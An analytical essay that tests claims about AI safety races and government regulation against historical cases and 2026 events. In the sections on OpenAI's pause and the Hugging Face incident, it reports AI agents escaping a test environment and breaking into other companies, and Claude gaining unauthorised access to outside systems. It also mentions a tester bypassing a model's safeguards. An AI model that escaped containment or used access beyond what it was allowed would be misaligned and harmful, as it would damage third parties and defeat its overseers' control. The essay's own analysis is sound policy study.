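In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. Making it safer reduces the risk each time a state uses it, but also tempts states to use it sooner.

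In one example, one state is ahead and enmity is fairly low, at 0.3. Both states wait if the powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster on each use, but always deploy the most powerful version they have if that chance is below about 17%. Reducing the risk per use from just above 20% to just below 17% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, although any further reduction would help. When enmity is higher, states are more willing to use the powerful version anyway, so making it safer is more likely to reduce the total risk.

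Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race isn't always the most dangerous. In their model, the danger depends on enmity and on how far behind the laggard is. A capable laggard that badly wants to beat its rival will gamble, because it has little other chance of winning, and the risk falls if it catches up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, by contrast, the leader is most reckless when a rival is right behind. Hatz mentions only the danger from closely matched competitors.

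### What we should see if the claim is true

"Cutting safety" needs a definition, because a company could spend more on safety every year while the danger from its models grew. The phrase could mean weaker promises, fewer precautions or a higher risk remaining after precautions. Outsiders can check promises most easily and can barely check the remaining risk.

The version tested here is that leading AI developers promise less, or take fewer precautions, when rivals are close than they would if they had no rivals. It applies when precautions cost time, when coming second is costly and when nobody forces every developer to take the same precautions. If it is true, we should see several things:

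- Developers weaken the promises and precautions that cost them most time, and keep the cheap ones.
- Developers are more careful when they have a clear lead.
- Fear of a rival has the same effect when the rival isn't really racing.
- Developers that refuse to slow down alone support measures that would slow everyone.
- The pattern is missing from industries in which an unsafe product can't win.

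If a company with a close rival accepted a long and costly delay for safety, that would count against the claim. So would evidence that developers without rivals cut safety just as much.

### Why aviation did not race to the bottom

Aviation is a useful test of this claim because airlines compete hard on thin margins and automation could save them money. Will Hunt's 2020 study, based partly on industry interviews, found little evidence that competition was overwhelming safety. According to *Research summary* (Gupta, 2020), firms were using automation to plan routes, predict maintenance and support decisions, but were not handing over full control of flights. Military aviation was even more cautious. Hunt called the result a gentle race to the top.

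Several conditions help explain this. A crash is public, and the manufacturer can face fines and lose future contracts and its reputation. Certification takes a long time, so a company can't win customers quickly with an untested plane. Airlines also discourage manufacturers from competing on safety, because doubt about one plane makes passengers nervous about all of them. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its planes were safer than Boeing's, many airlines objected and Airbus withdrew it.

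The airline industry also shares information about its mistakes. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) describes a system in which anyone working in American aviation can report a problem anonymously and without punishment. Analysts then search the reports for signs of future accidents. The risk of dying as a passenger on an American airline is now below 1 in 98 million.

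In the first model, skipping precautions does little to raise an aircraft maker's score. Aviation's caution is therefore strong evidence against the claim that competition always erodes safety, but only weak evidence against the narrower version, which doesn't cover industries like this one. If such caution had a 30% chance under the broad claim and an 80% chance under the narrower one, the likelihood ratio would favour the narrower claim by about 2.7. Hunt's interviewees also had a reason to describe their own industry as careful.

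Even aviation has exceptions. Boeing developed the 737 MAX partly to answer a new Airbus model, and one of the planes crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. Congressional investigators concluded that pressure to compete with Airbus had contributed to Boeing's mistakes.

AI companies meet few of aviation's conditions. An AI model may harm people who never bought it, and companies can release a new model within months. The cause of an AI failure can also be hard to find, whereas investigators can usually establish why a plane crashed. The best argument for expecting AI to follow aviation is that public mistrust could hurt all AI companies at once, as a crash hurts all airlines.

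### Races against rivals who weren't racing

Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* describes two cases in which the United States hurried to beat an opponent that had decided not to compete. Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb believed they were racing Hitler. But Germany decided against a full bomb project in 1942, because it would take three or four years and require materials and workers that the arms industry wanted elsewhere. The physicist Werner Heisenberg also couldn't guarantee that a bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. At its peak, the American project spent 0.4% of US GDP a year.

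In the late 1950s, American analysts feared a "missile gap". The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961. That June, a secret new estimate put the number at four, when the United States had about forty. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at RAND, concluded that the Soviet leadership had passed up its only chance to gain the ability to disarm the United States. Belfield thinks this overestimate brought the American build-up forward by around five years.

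These cases support the prediction that belief in a rival is enough to speed a project up, but they are weaker evidence that it makes people less careful. The physicists calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere in 1942, when their fear of Germany was at its height. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, so fear of a German bomb can't explain why they went ahead. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos after learning in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, but few colleagues followed. If the race had been their main motive, more of them should have stopped when it ended.

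Belfield chose these cases because they were mistakes, so they don't show how often countries wrongly believe they are in a race. He acknowledges that countries also make the opposite error of underestimating a rival, as with the first Soviet bomb.

Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance makes a race safer applies to teams that have no reason to think a rival is ahead. The missile gap doesn't contradict it, because the Air Force had a specific, false belief that the Soviet Union was ahead. Trager (2024) notes in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* that overestimating a rival can lead a country to put too much into capability and too little into safety. A country that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. Better intelligence about Chinese AI projects could therefore calm American developers or alarm them, depending on what it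 revealed.

### Changes to company safety policies

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, committing to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that had followed by early 2026.

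Anthropic had hoped to start a "race to the top", and the copying is some evidence that it did. The rival explanation is that promises about future dangers were very easy to make in 2023, even for a company that would later break them. If this much copying had a 60% chance of happening if competition weakens promises and a 75% chance if it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 0.8, which is slight evidence against the claim.

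In May 2025, Anthropic began using a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of revisions that it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard the same month. The standard had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered. The revised version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders under a state's control. Anthropic's stated reason was that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, which doesn't require stealing the model.

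A less flattering explanation is that Anthropic couldn't meet the full standard without delaying a launch. The timing fits that explanation, but it could also be because people reread a standard closely when they are about to apply it. If the change had a 30% chance under competitive pressure and a 20% chance without it, the likelihood ratio is 1.5.

The biggest revision took effect on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The company attributed the change to a "collective action problem" in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive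 telling *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and weak regulation.

Other parts of the policy closely fit Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its closest competitors have strong safety measures that it hasn't yet matched.

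There are several rival explanations:

- **Unclear tests:** In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.
- **Impossible safeguards:** The company also pointed out that RAND thought the strongest protection against state hackers was "currently not possible". A company without competitors would have had this problem too.
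- **Bad incentives:** Williams and Freund describe the argument that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since this would trigger costly safeguards or a pause.
- **Pentagon pressure:** Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* connected the change with a Pentagon pressure campaign, and mentioned the reported use of Anthropic's model Claude in the January 2026 raid on Venezuela. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had argued for it for about a year, which puts the idea well before the raid.
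- **An empty promise:** In a comment quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described the policy as empty and wrote that such cynicism kept turning out right. A reader reasonably asked where Yudkowsky had called it empty in advance.

The last explanation has some support. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always kept the right to relax key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But the exception grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a catastrophe. A year later it covered any rival about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. By 2026 the strongest safeguards were only recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wouldn't have needed to make these revisions if its promise had been empty from the start.

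A company might blame competition even if it dropped an awkward commitment for other reasons, so its public explanation deserves less weight than a private message would. If there was a 45% chance that the company would drop the pause and cite rivals when competition weakens promises, and a 15% chance when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 3, which triples the odds that competition weakens promises.

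Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, however, which is slight evidence against the claim that competition erodes existing precautions. If this outcome had a 65% chance when the claim is true and a 90% chance when it is false, the likelihood ratio is about 0.7.

Whether Anthropic is right that pausing alone could make the world less safe depends partly on how many rivals it has. Armstrong and colleagues don't work out what happens when one team publicly commits to full safety, but their assumptions imply the answer. In the starting case with two ignorant teams, the rival becomes likely to win anyway, so it has more to lose from a disaster. It therefore raises its safety level from 0.5 to about 0.82, and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. Even the committed team does better, with an expected payoff of 0.33 instead of 0.25.

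With five teams, a lone commitment lowers the risk only from 80% to about 75%, because the other four keep racing. The committed team's chance of winning drops from one in five to about one in 5,000. Anthropic has several serious rivals, so its situation is closer to the five-team case. But a lone commitment still lowers the risk slightly in the model, so the argument that a lone pause would increase it depends on something the model leaves out, such as the value of Anthropic's safety research to everyone else.

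### OpenAI's pause and the calls to slow down

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training its models.

A developer in a close race stopped work because of a danger, which would be less likely if the claim were true. But any company has to find out how its own agents escaped, whatever competition it faces, and a short pause sets it back little. A likelihood ratio of 0.7 seems fair for a pause of days or weeks, but a pause of several months would justify a much lower ratio.

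A week later, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

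In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said it supported this work because it expected AI development to accelerate so much at some point that the world might need to pace it. The rival explanation is that people signed because the breach had just frightened them and a letter about future tools required no sacrifice. Both explanations make the letter fairly likely, so the likelihood ratio is perhaps 1.3.

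Company leaders made similar points. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulators stepping in. Axios reported that, after the breach, Altman said on a podcast that it might be necessary to pace AI development to give society time to prepare for some of the new capabilities.

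A company that fears being overtaken has good reason to want rules that also bind its rivals, so the claim explains the first of these remarks well. But leaders may also want credit for caution without expecting anyone to slow them down. Altman had been a leading advocate of faster AI development, and the breach probably explains his change of tone better than pressure from rivals does. If the remarks together had a 60% chance of being made if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false, the likelihood ratio is 1.5.

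Multiplying all these ratios would count some evidence twice. Amodei runs Anthropic, signed the letter and had suggested that one company couldn't slow down alone, so the policy, the letter and the remarks are not independent evidence. With a starting probability of 50%, counting only the copied frameworks and the February decision gives about 71% for the claim that competition weakens safety promises. Counting the May 2025 change, the safeguards Anthropic kept and OpenAI's pause gives about 42% for the claim that competition erodes precautions already in place. These figures are rough, and the second could change a great deal if companies published how long they tested each model and what they skipped.

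### Do the calls contradict the claim?

Company leaders may want to slow down even if competition is making them cut safety. Racing teams in the model would want the same thing, because in the starting case each can expect a payoff of 0.25 from racing and 0.5 if both take full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way to escape the race. Calls for a coordinated slowdown therefore follow from the claim, as long as the companies making them keep racing until they have an agreement. Such calls contradict only the stronger claim that rivals never want to stop.

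An agreement would still be hard to keep. If one team takes full precautions, the other can raise its payoff from 0.5 to about 0.54 by secretly taking fewer, which lowers the honest team's payoff to 0.33. Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating although both would do better by cooperating. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) finds that rivals can sometimes keep a pact without outside enforcement. In such a pact, the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Whether this works depends partly on how far behind the laggard is.

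An agreement that the companies could verify would test the claim better than open letters. If competition has been keeping them from slowing down, we should expect them to test their models for longer and release them later once the agreement is in place. If they keep the same schedule, they probably never wanted to slow down.

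## Testing claims that accidents and growing power bring government action

If AI companies can't slow down alone, somebody has to make them slow down together, most likely a government. There are two familiar claims about when governments will act. The first is that effective regulation results from a warning shot, which is an AI incident serious enough to show the danger but not serious enough to prevent a response. The second is that states take control of AI as it becomes strategically important.

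### Early hopes and doubts

People who expect AI to become powerful over years rather than days have the most reason to hope for useful warning shots, because they expect time to learn from experience, notice warning signs and agree that there is a problem. Krakovna (2020) replied in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* that COVID-19 had offered the same advantages and most institutions had wasted them. Few countries had applied the lessons of SARS, a related disease that spread in 2003. Many did little in February 2020, when they could have stocked up on masks and tests, and some newspapers were still comparing COVID-19 to flu in March.

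Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had described another way for warnings to fail. In its scenario, driverless trucks crash, a military drone fires on civilians, and some people demand regulation. But the systems have fewer accidents as they become smarter, so the people who raised the alarm lose credibility just as AI becomes truly dangerous.

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a more general reason for doubt in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The essay draws on a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but people leave when it rings because they know that leaving won't look foolish. Yudkowsky argued that nothing would give people the same assurance about AGI. His argument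 concerns signs that AGI is approaching, not accidents, so a widely reported accident might still make it respectable to act.

The second claim is about as old as the first. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that governments would probably try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted an American government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, arguing that no government would let a start-up develop superintelligence. He drew nearly the opposite lesson from COVID-19, when the United States ignored the early signs but within weeks had closed much of the country and Congress was spending trillions of dollars.

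### Why some disasters change the law

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that a new policy usually needs three things at once: a problem that officials are paying attention to, a proposal that specialists have already worked out, and a favourable political mood. A disaster can draw officials' attention to a problem, but that attention soon fades, so the proposal's supporters have to be ready.

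Thomas Birkland tested this idea in *After Disaster* (1997) by comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that worse harm is possible, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. Such events changed policy mainly where organised groups were ready to use them. Congress had argued for about 15 years over who should pay for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, and it passed a law the next year. Hurricanes did enormous damage, but few people campaigned about them, and policy changed less.

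To test the first claim, we need a version that could fail. Suppose it means that within two years of a warning shot, the government concerned adopts binding rules that reduce the danger and that it would not have adopted otherwise. Four well-known disasters give mixed results:

| Disaster | Deaths | Lasting rules |
|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | About 100 | Strong: companies must show that a drug is safe before selling it |
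| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None known | Strong: new standards for training, control rooms and emergency plans |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 within months, with estimates of later cancer deaths in the thousands | Mixed: quick treaties on notification and assistance, but a weak one on reactor safety |
| COVID-19, 2020 | More than 7 million reported | Weak: an international agreement with its most disputed part unfinished |

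An American company made Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine, with a poisonous solvent. The company had tested the medicine's flavour but not its safety, and no law required a safety test. Officials could seize it only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. Congress had been considering a new drug law since 1933. Within nine months of the deaths, it added a requirement for proof of safety and passed the law. From 1960 an official used that law to keep thalidomide off the American market, while the drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children elsewhere.

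At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, part of a reactor core melted but little radiation escaped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already had the authority to set conditions for reactors and shut them down, so it could impose new standards without waiting for Congress. The power companies also founded their own inspection body, partly because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

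Five months after Chernobyl, countries adopted treaties on reporting nuclear accidents and helping one another respond to them. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on both subjects before the accident. Countries did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety until 1994, and it relies on reports and peer review, with no penalties.

COVID-19 killed far more people than the other three combined, but it produced the weakest lasting rules. Governments still disagree about whether the virus came from an animal market or a laboratory, and each origin would call for different rules. World Health Organization members adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, and left the terms for sharing virus samples and the resulting vaccines to later talks.

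The number of deaths clearly doesn't explain the differences. Strong rules followed when somebody had already drafted them or a regulator could impose them, when people agreed on the cause, and when one government could act alone. Four hand-picked cases can't show which condition matters most, though the *Exxon Valdez* case suggests that having a draft ready is important.

COVID-19 also suggests that Krakovna and Aschenbrenner can both be right. Governments ignored the early signs, took drastic emergency action, and then did much less to prevent the next pandemic. South Korea shows that a smaller warning can lead a government to prepare. After an outbreak of MERS, a related disease, killed 38 people there in 2015, the government changed its laws to allow faster test approval and better contact tracing, which helped it in 2020.

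### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models in a closed environment. Hundreds of AI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) notes that OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off for the test. OpenAI took about a week to notice the break-in, according to a letter from members of Congress quoted in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* reports that nine days later Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests.

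The incident fits Birkland's definition well. It was sudden and unprecedented, it raised the possibility of worse to come, and most officials learned about it when the public did. But nobody is known to have been hurt, so it resembles Three Mile Island more than the 1937 poisonings.

OpenAI paused training and let outside investigators in. By September it was also asking Congress for mandatory testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. But Sam Altman declined an invitation to testify before a Senate subcommittee.

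METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI, where they spent a total of six days. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), after OpenAI had removed some information. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR now wants outside researchers to have deep access after such incidents, and accepts that a full investigation could take months. One reader of METR's report argued on the forum LessWrong that Congress should compel companies to accept investigators as independent as those who study plane crashes. This would be a real change, because OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident a major warning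 shot that "might be the last one we get".

California responded more strongly than any other government. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported in "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards". A non-profit group had already sued OpenAI in a California court in September. The group wants an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. OpenAI called that suit "completely without merit". A court order could bind OpenAI without any new law, though it would not directly bind other developers.

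Congress reacted within two days. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on 23 July that a new bill would let the government restrict or shut down risky models. The Department of Homeland Security would hold this power (Sweezy, 2026, *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*). In August, 19 House members asked for hearings with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. In September, Republican and Democratic senators separately demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*). Ten House members from both parties then called the recent incidents "warning shots" and asked their leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. The House was about to leave for a recess that would last until after the midterm elections.

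The Senate subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted developers to pay for harm their agents cause, as manufacturers pay for faulty products. The White House preferred a "morally binding" safety pledge, which the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed as unenforceable. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. By early December Congress had passed no law in response to the incident.

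### What the incident caused

Much of this would have looked similar without the incident. The executive order on testing advanced models, the restrictions on Anthropic's models and the limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 all date from June. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published twelve days before OpenAI's disclosure, lists one bill that would require some AI models to be evaluated before deployment and a draft bill on transparency and security testing. In 2025, California passed a law requiring large developers of advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

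Lori Trahan, one of the ten House members who signed the September letter, had already called for outside audits and enforceable safety rules in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's early June *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. Her position is therefore evidence that the incident gave existing supporters of regulation a new argument, but not that it won new supporters.

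LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites a Semafor report on a safety bill that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating in September. People familiar with the talks said the main motive was an Anthropic researcher's resignation over safety fears. The resignation may have had more influence because the Hugging Face incident had already frightened people, but the bill can't be attributed to that incident alone.

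The incident directly caused METR's investigation, the lawsuits and Hawley's inquiry, since none of them would make sense without it. It probably also explains the timing of the kill-switch bill. Two days is very little time to write a bill from scratch, so somebody had probably worked out at least part of the idea beforehand, as Kingdon would expect.

The lack of a federal law so far is weak evidence against the claim. Congress took about nine months to act after the sulfanilamide deaths, 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and 26 months to create the Federal Aviation Agency after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Only four and a half months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure. If a law this soon had a 10% chance when the claim is true and a 2% chance when it is false, the absence of one has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.98, or about 0.92. Someone who gave the claim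 a 50% chance should lower that to about 48%.

The conditions that separated the earlier cases are more informative. Three of them favor government action, since several drafts are ready, one government could act alone, and OpenAI admits that its own agents were responsible. But the United States has no AI regulator that could impose new rules by itself, as the nuclear regulator did in 1979. Politicians are also divided. FedScoop reported that Donald Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" in the same week that the ten House members wrote their letter. So the incident made worry about AI respectable for many members of Congress, but not for the president, who can veto their bills. Its effect on Congress counts somewhat against a broad reading of Yudkowsky's argument.

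The verdict on the first claim is that warning shots get officials' attention but don't reliably bring effective rules. The first half is about 95% likely to be true. As for the second, this incident has, as a rough estimate, a one in three chance of leading to binding federal rules on AI testing by July 2028, though the divided mood could easily shift that by 20 percentage points either way. A federal law passed by then would reverse the verdict if it contained an enforceable requirement that was in no draft before July 2026, such as secure containment during companies' internal tests. The 1938 proof-of-safety rule was this kind of addition. If the law only revived older drafts, it would be unclear whether the incident had made the difference.

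### Leung's three technologies

The second claim has been tested more systematically against history. In *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) studied the history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States. Leung calls these strategic general purpose technologies because each had many uses, could create great economic value and could substantially affect national security.

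Leung's model follows governments, companies and researchers through three phases. First, researchers make the basic discoveries, often with government money. Companies then turn the discoveries into products and take over most of the funding. In the last phase, the government depends on companies for the best technology but tries to stop them from spreading it to foreign rivals. The model includes seven predictions about how the three groups' relationships change as the technology matures:

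| Prediction | Aerospace | Biotechnology | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government relies more on companies' technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government does more to stop companies spreading it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government plays a smaller part in supporting research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Companies play a larger part in supporting research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government does more to stop researchers spreading knowledge | No | Yes | Yes |
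| Companies face more anger for selling to the government | No | No | Yes |
| Researchers clash more with companies over ethics | No | Yes | No |

That is 16 correct out of 21. The two predictions about government control were right in five of six cases. The exception was aerospace researchers, who mostly worked for the government or its contractors, so there was little conflict over what they could share.

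Governments that try to control a technology don't always succeed. The American government tightened export rules on satellites because it feared China, and on biological materials because it feared terrorism. With cryptography it also seized patents and promoted weaker standards, but strong cryptography spread anyway, and companies eventually won looser export rules. The government did better with aerospace, where it was the industry's main customer and most companies could not survive without its contracts.

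The test has two weaknesses. All three histories are American, so they provide little evidence about China. Leung also selected technologies that matter to national security, so the government's attempts to control them are less surprising. A stronger test would include technologies that looked strategically important at first but governments did not try to control.

Leung's forecasts for AI avoid the second problem, because Leung published them in 2019. Leung predicted that the government would use export controls more, but that these would work poorly on software and anger companies and researchers. Leung also expected some AI companies to serve the military willingly and others to refuse. Researchers would lose influence, Leung predicted, even though they had just persuaded Google to leave a Pentagon drone project. Leung called the forecasts deliberately conservative and acknowledged that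 AI could be an exception.

### The American government's actions in June 2026

On 2 June, Trump signed an order that he had cancelled days earlier because he thought it might be too burdensome. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency must use a secret benchmark to decide which models have advanced enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and under one clause, nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

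Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

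The two sides disagree about the reason. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could help someone build a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only minor flaws that other companies' public models could also find. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions a third account, that Anthropic had angered the White House by sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company.

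On 26 June the department made an exception for some trusted partners, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Mythos 5 came back only for approved American organisations. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that in return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models.

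OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying it didn't think such a process "should become the long-term default".

These events support the second claim only if the government acted because AI had become strategically important. An obvious alternative is that it acted out of hostility to Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in March. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export order, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to treat similar models the same way.

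If the order had a 30% chance under a motive of strategic concern and a 40% chance under hostility, it slightly favours hostility, with a likelihood ratio of 0.75. But hostility to Anthropic doesn't explain why the government pressured OpenAI two weeks later. If that pressure had a 50% chance under strategic concern and a 10% chance under hostility, its ratio is 5, and multiplying the two ratios gives 3.75. Someone who began at even odds should then give strategic concern a probability of 79%. The government might also have restricted OpenAI to look fair. If this raises the 10% to 20%, the probability of strategic concern falls to 65%.

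The administration generally dislikes regulation, which makes this episode close to a least-likely case for the claim and therefore stronger evidence for it. Trump had cancelled an earlier rule that put some models' weights under export control, and the June order promised to avoid "overly burdensome regulation". However, the administration's concern about China made government action more likely than this record suggests.

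### Does this amount to licensing?

Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) recalls an argument from early June that the order would in practice create compulsory approval, and treats the handling of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agrees that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The government reportedly finished the framework in early August but had not published it by October, when Conner (2026) discussed it in *The Many Open Questions*.

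The opposing argument relies on the order's text. Just Security pointed out on 8 June that the president couldn't lawfully create a licensing system without a statute, and predicted that courts would quickly block any attempt to do so. The export order doesn't refute this, because the Commerce Department probably relied on a 2018 law, though that law may not cover a chatbot. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt to its model and gets a reply. In January the House had passed a bill to bring foreign remote access to controlled technology under export law, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

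The description was almost literally true for Anthropic in June. The letter required an export licence before any foreigner could use the models, which in practice closed them to everyone. OpenAI received only a request, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that refused one. The United States lacks most of what makes licensing predictable, such as public criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the process "almost vibes-based". Dario Amodei had argued that month that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, but he wanted its decisions to be based on outside assessments and protected against political favouritism.

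"Licensing at the government's discretion" is therefore a fair description of how the June cases worked. It would no longer be fair if a developer declined the review, released a covered model anyway and faced no consequences.

### Which forms of control arrived

| Prediction | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Export controls on AI (Leung) | Came true, and went as far as a model already on sale |
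| Export controls work poorly on software (Leung) | Mixed |
| Companies split over serving the military (Leung) | Partly true: Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon, while other companies went on supplying it |
| Researchers lose influence (Leung) | Wrong so far |
| Government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 (Aschenbrenner) | Hasn't happened, but the deadline is still open |
| Nationalisation of a leading project (Bostrom) | Hasn't happened, and may not be due |

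Export controls worked within hours on Fable 5 because the model runs on Anthropic's servers. Cryptography was harder to control because anyone could copy the software. Models that people can download are hard to control for the same reason, and the strongest of them are Chinese. National Law Review notes that the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights. The US government could not recall those weights once they were published.

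Leung's forecast about researchers looks the least accurate so far. One researcher's resignation helped prompt a Senate bill, and more than a thousand AI company employees signed the letter asking for tools to slow AI development. Leung did allow that AI researchers might be unusually mission-driven. Researchers have also been more successful at getting attention than at changing policy, so the forecast could still come true.

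None of the three writers described the arrangement the government chose, in which private companies keep building the models and officials negotiate over who can use them. The closest precedent is in Leung's history of cryptography, where the National Security Agency asked researchers to submit papers for voluntary review before publishing them.

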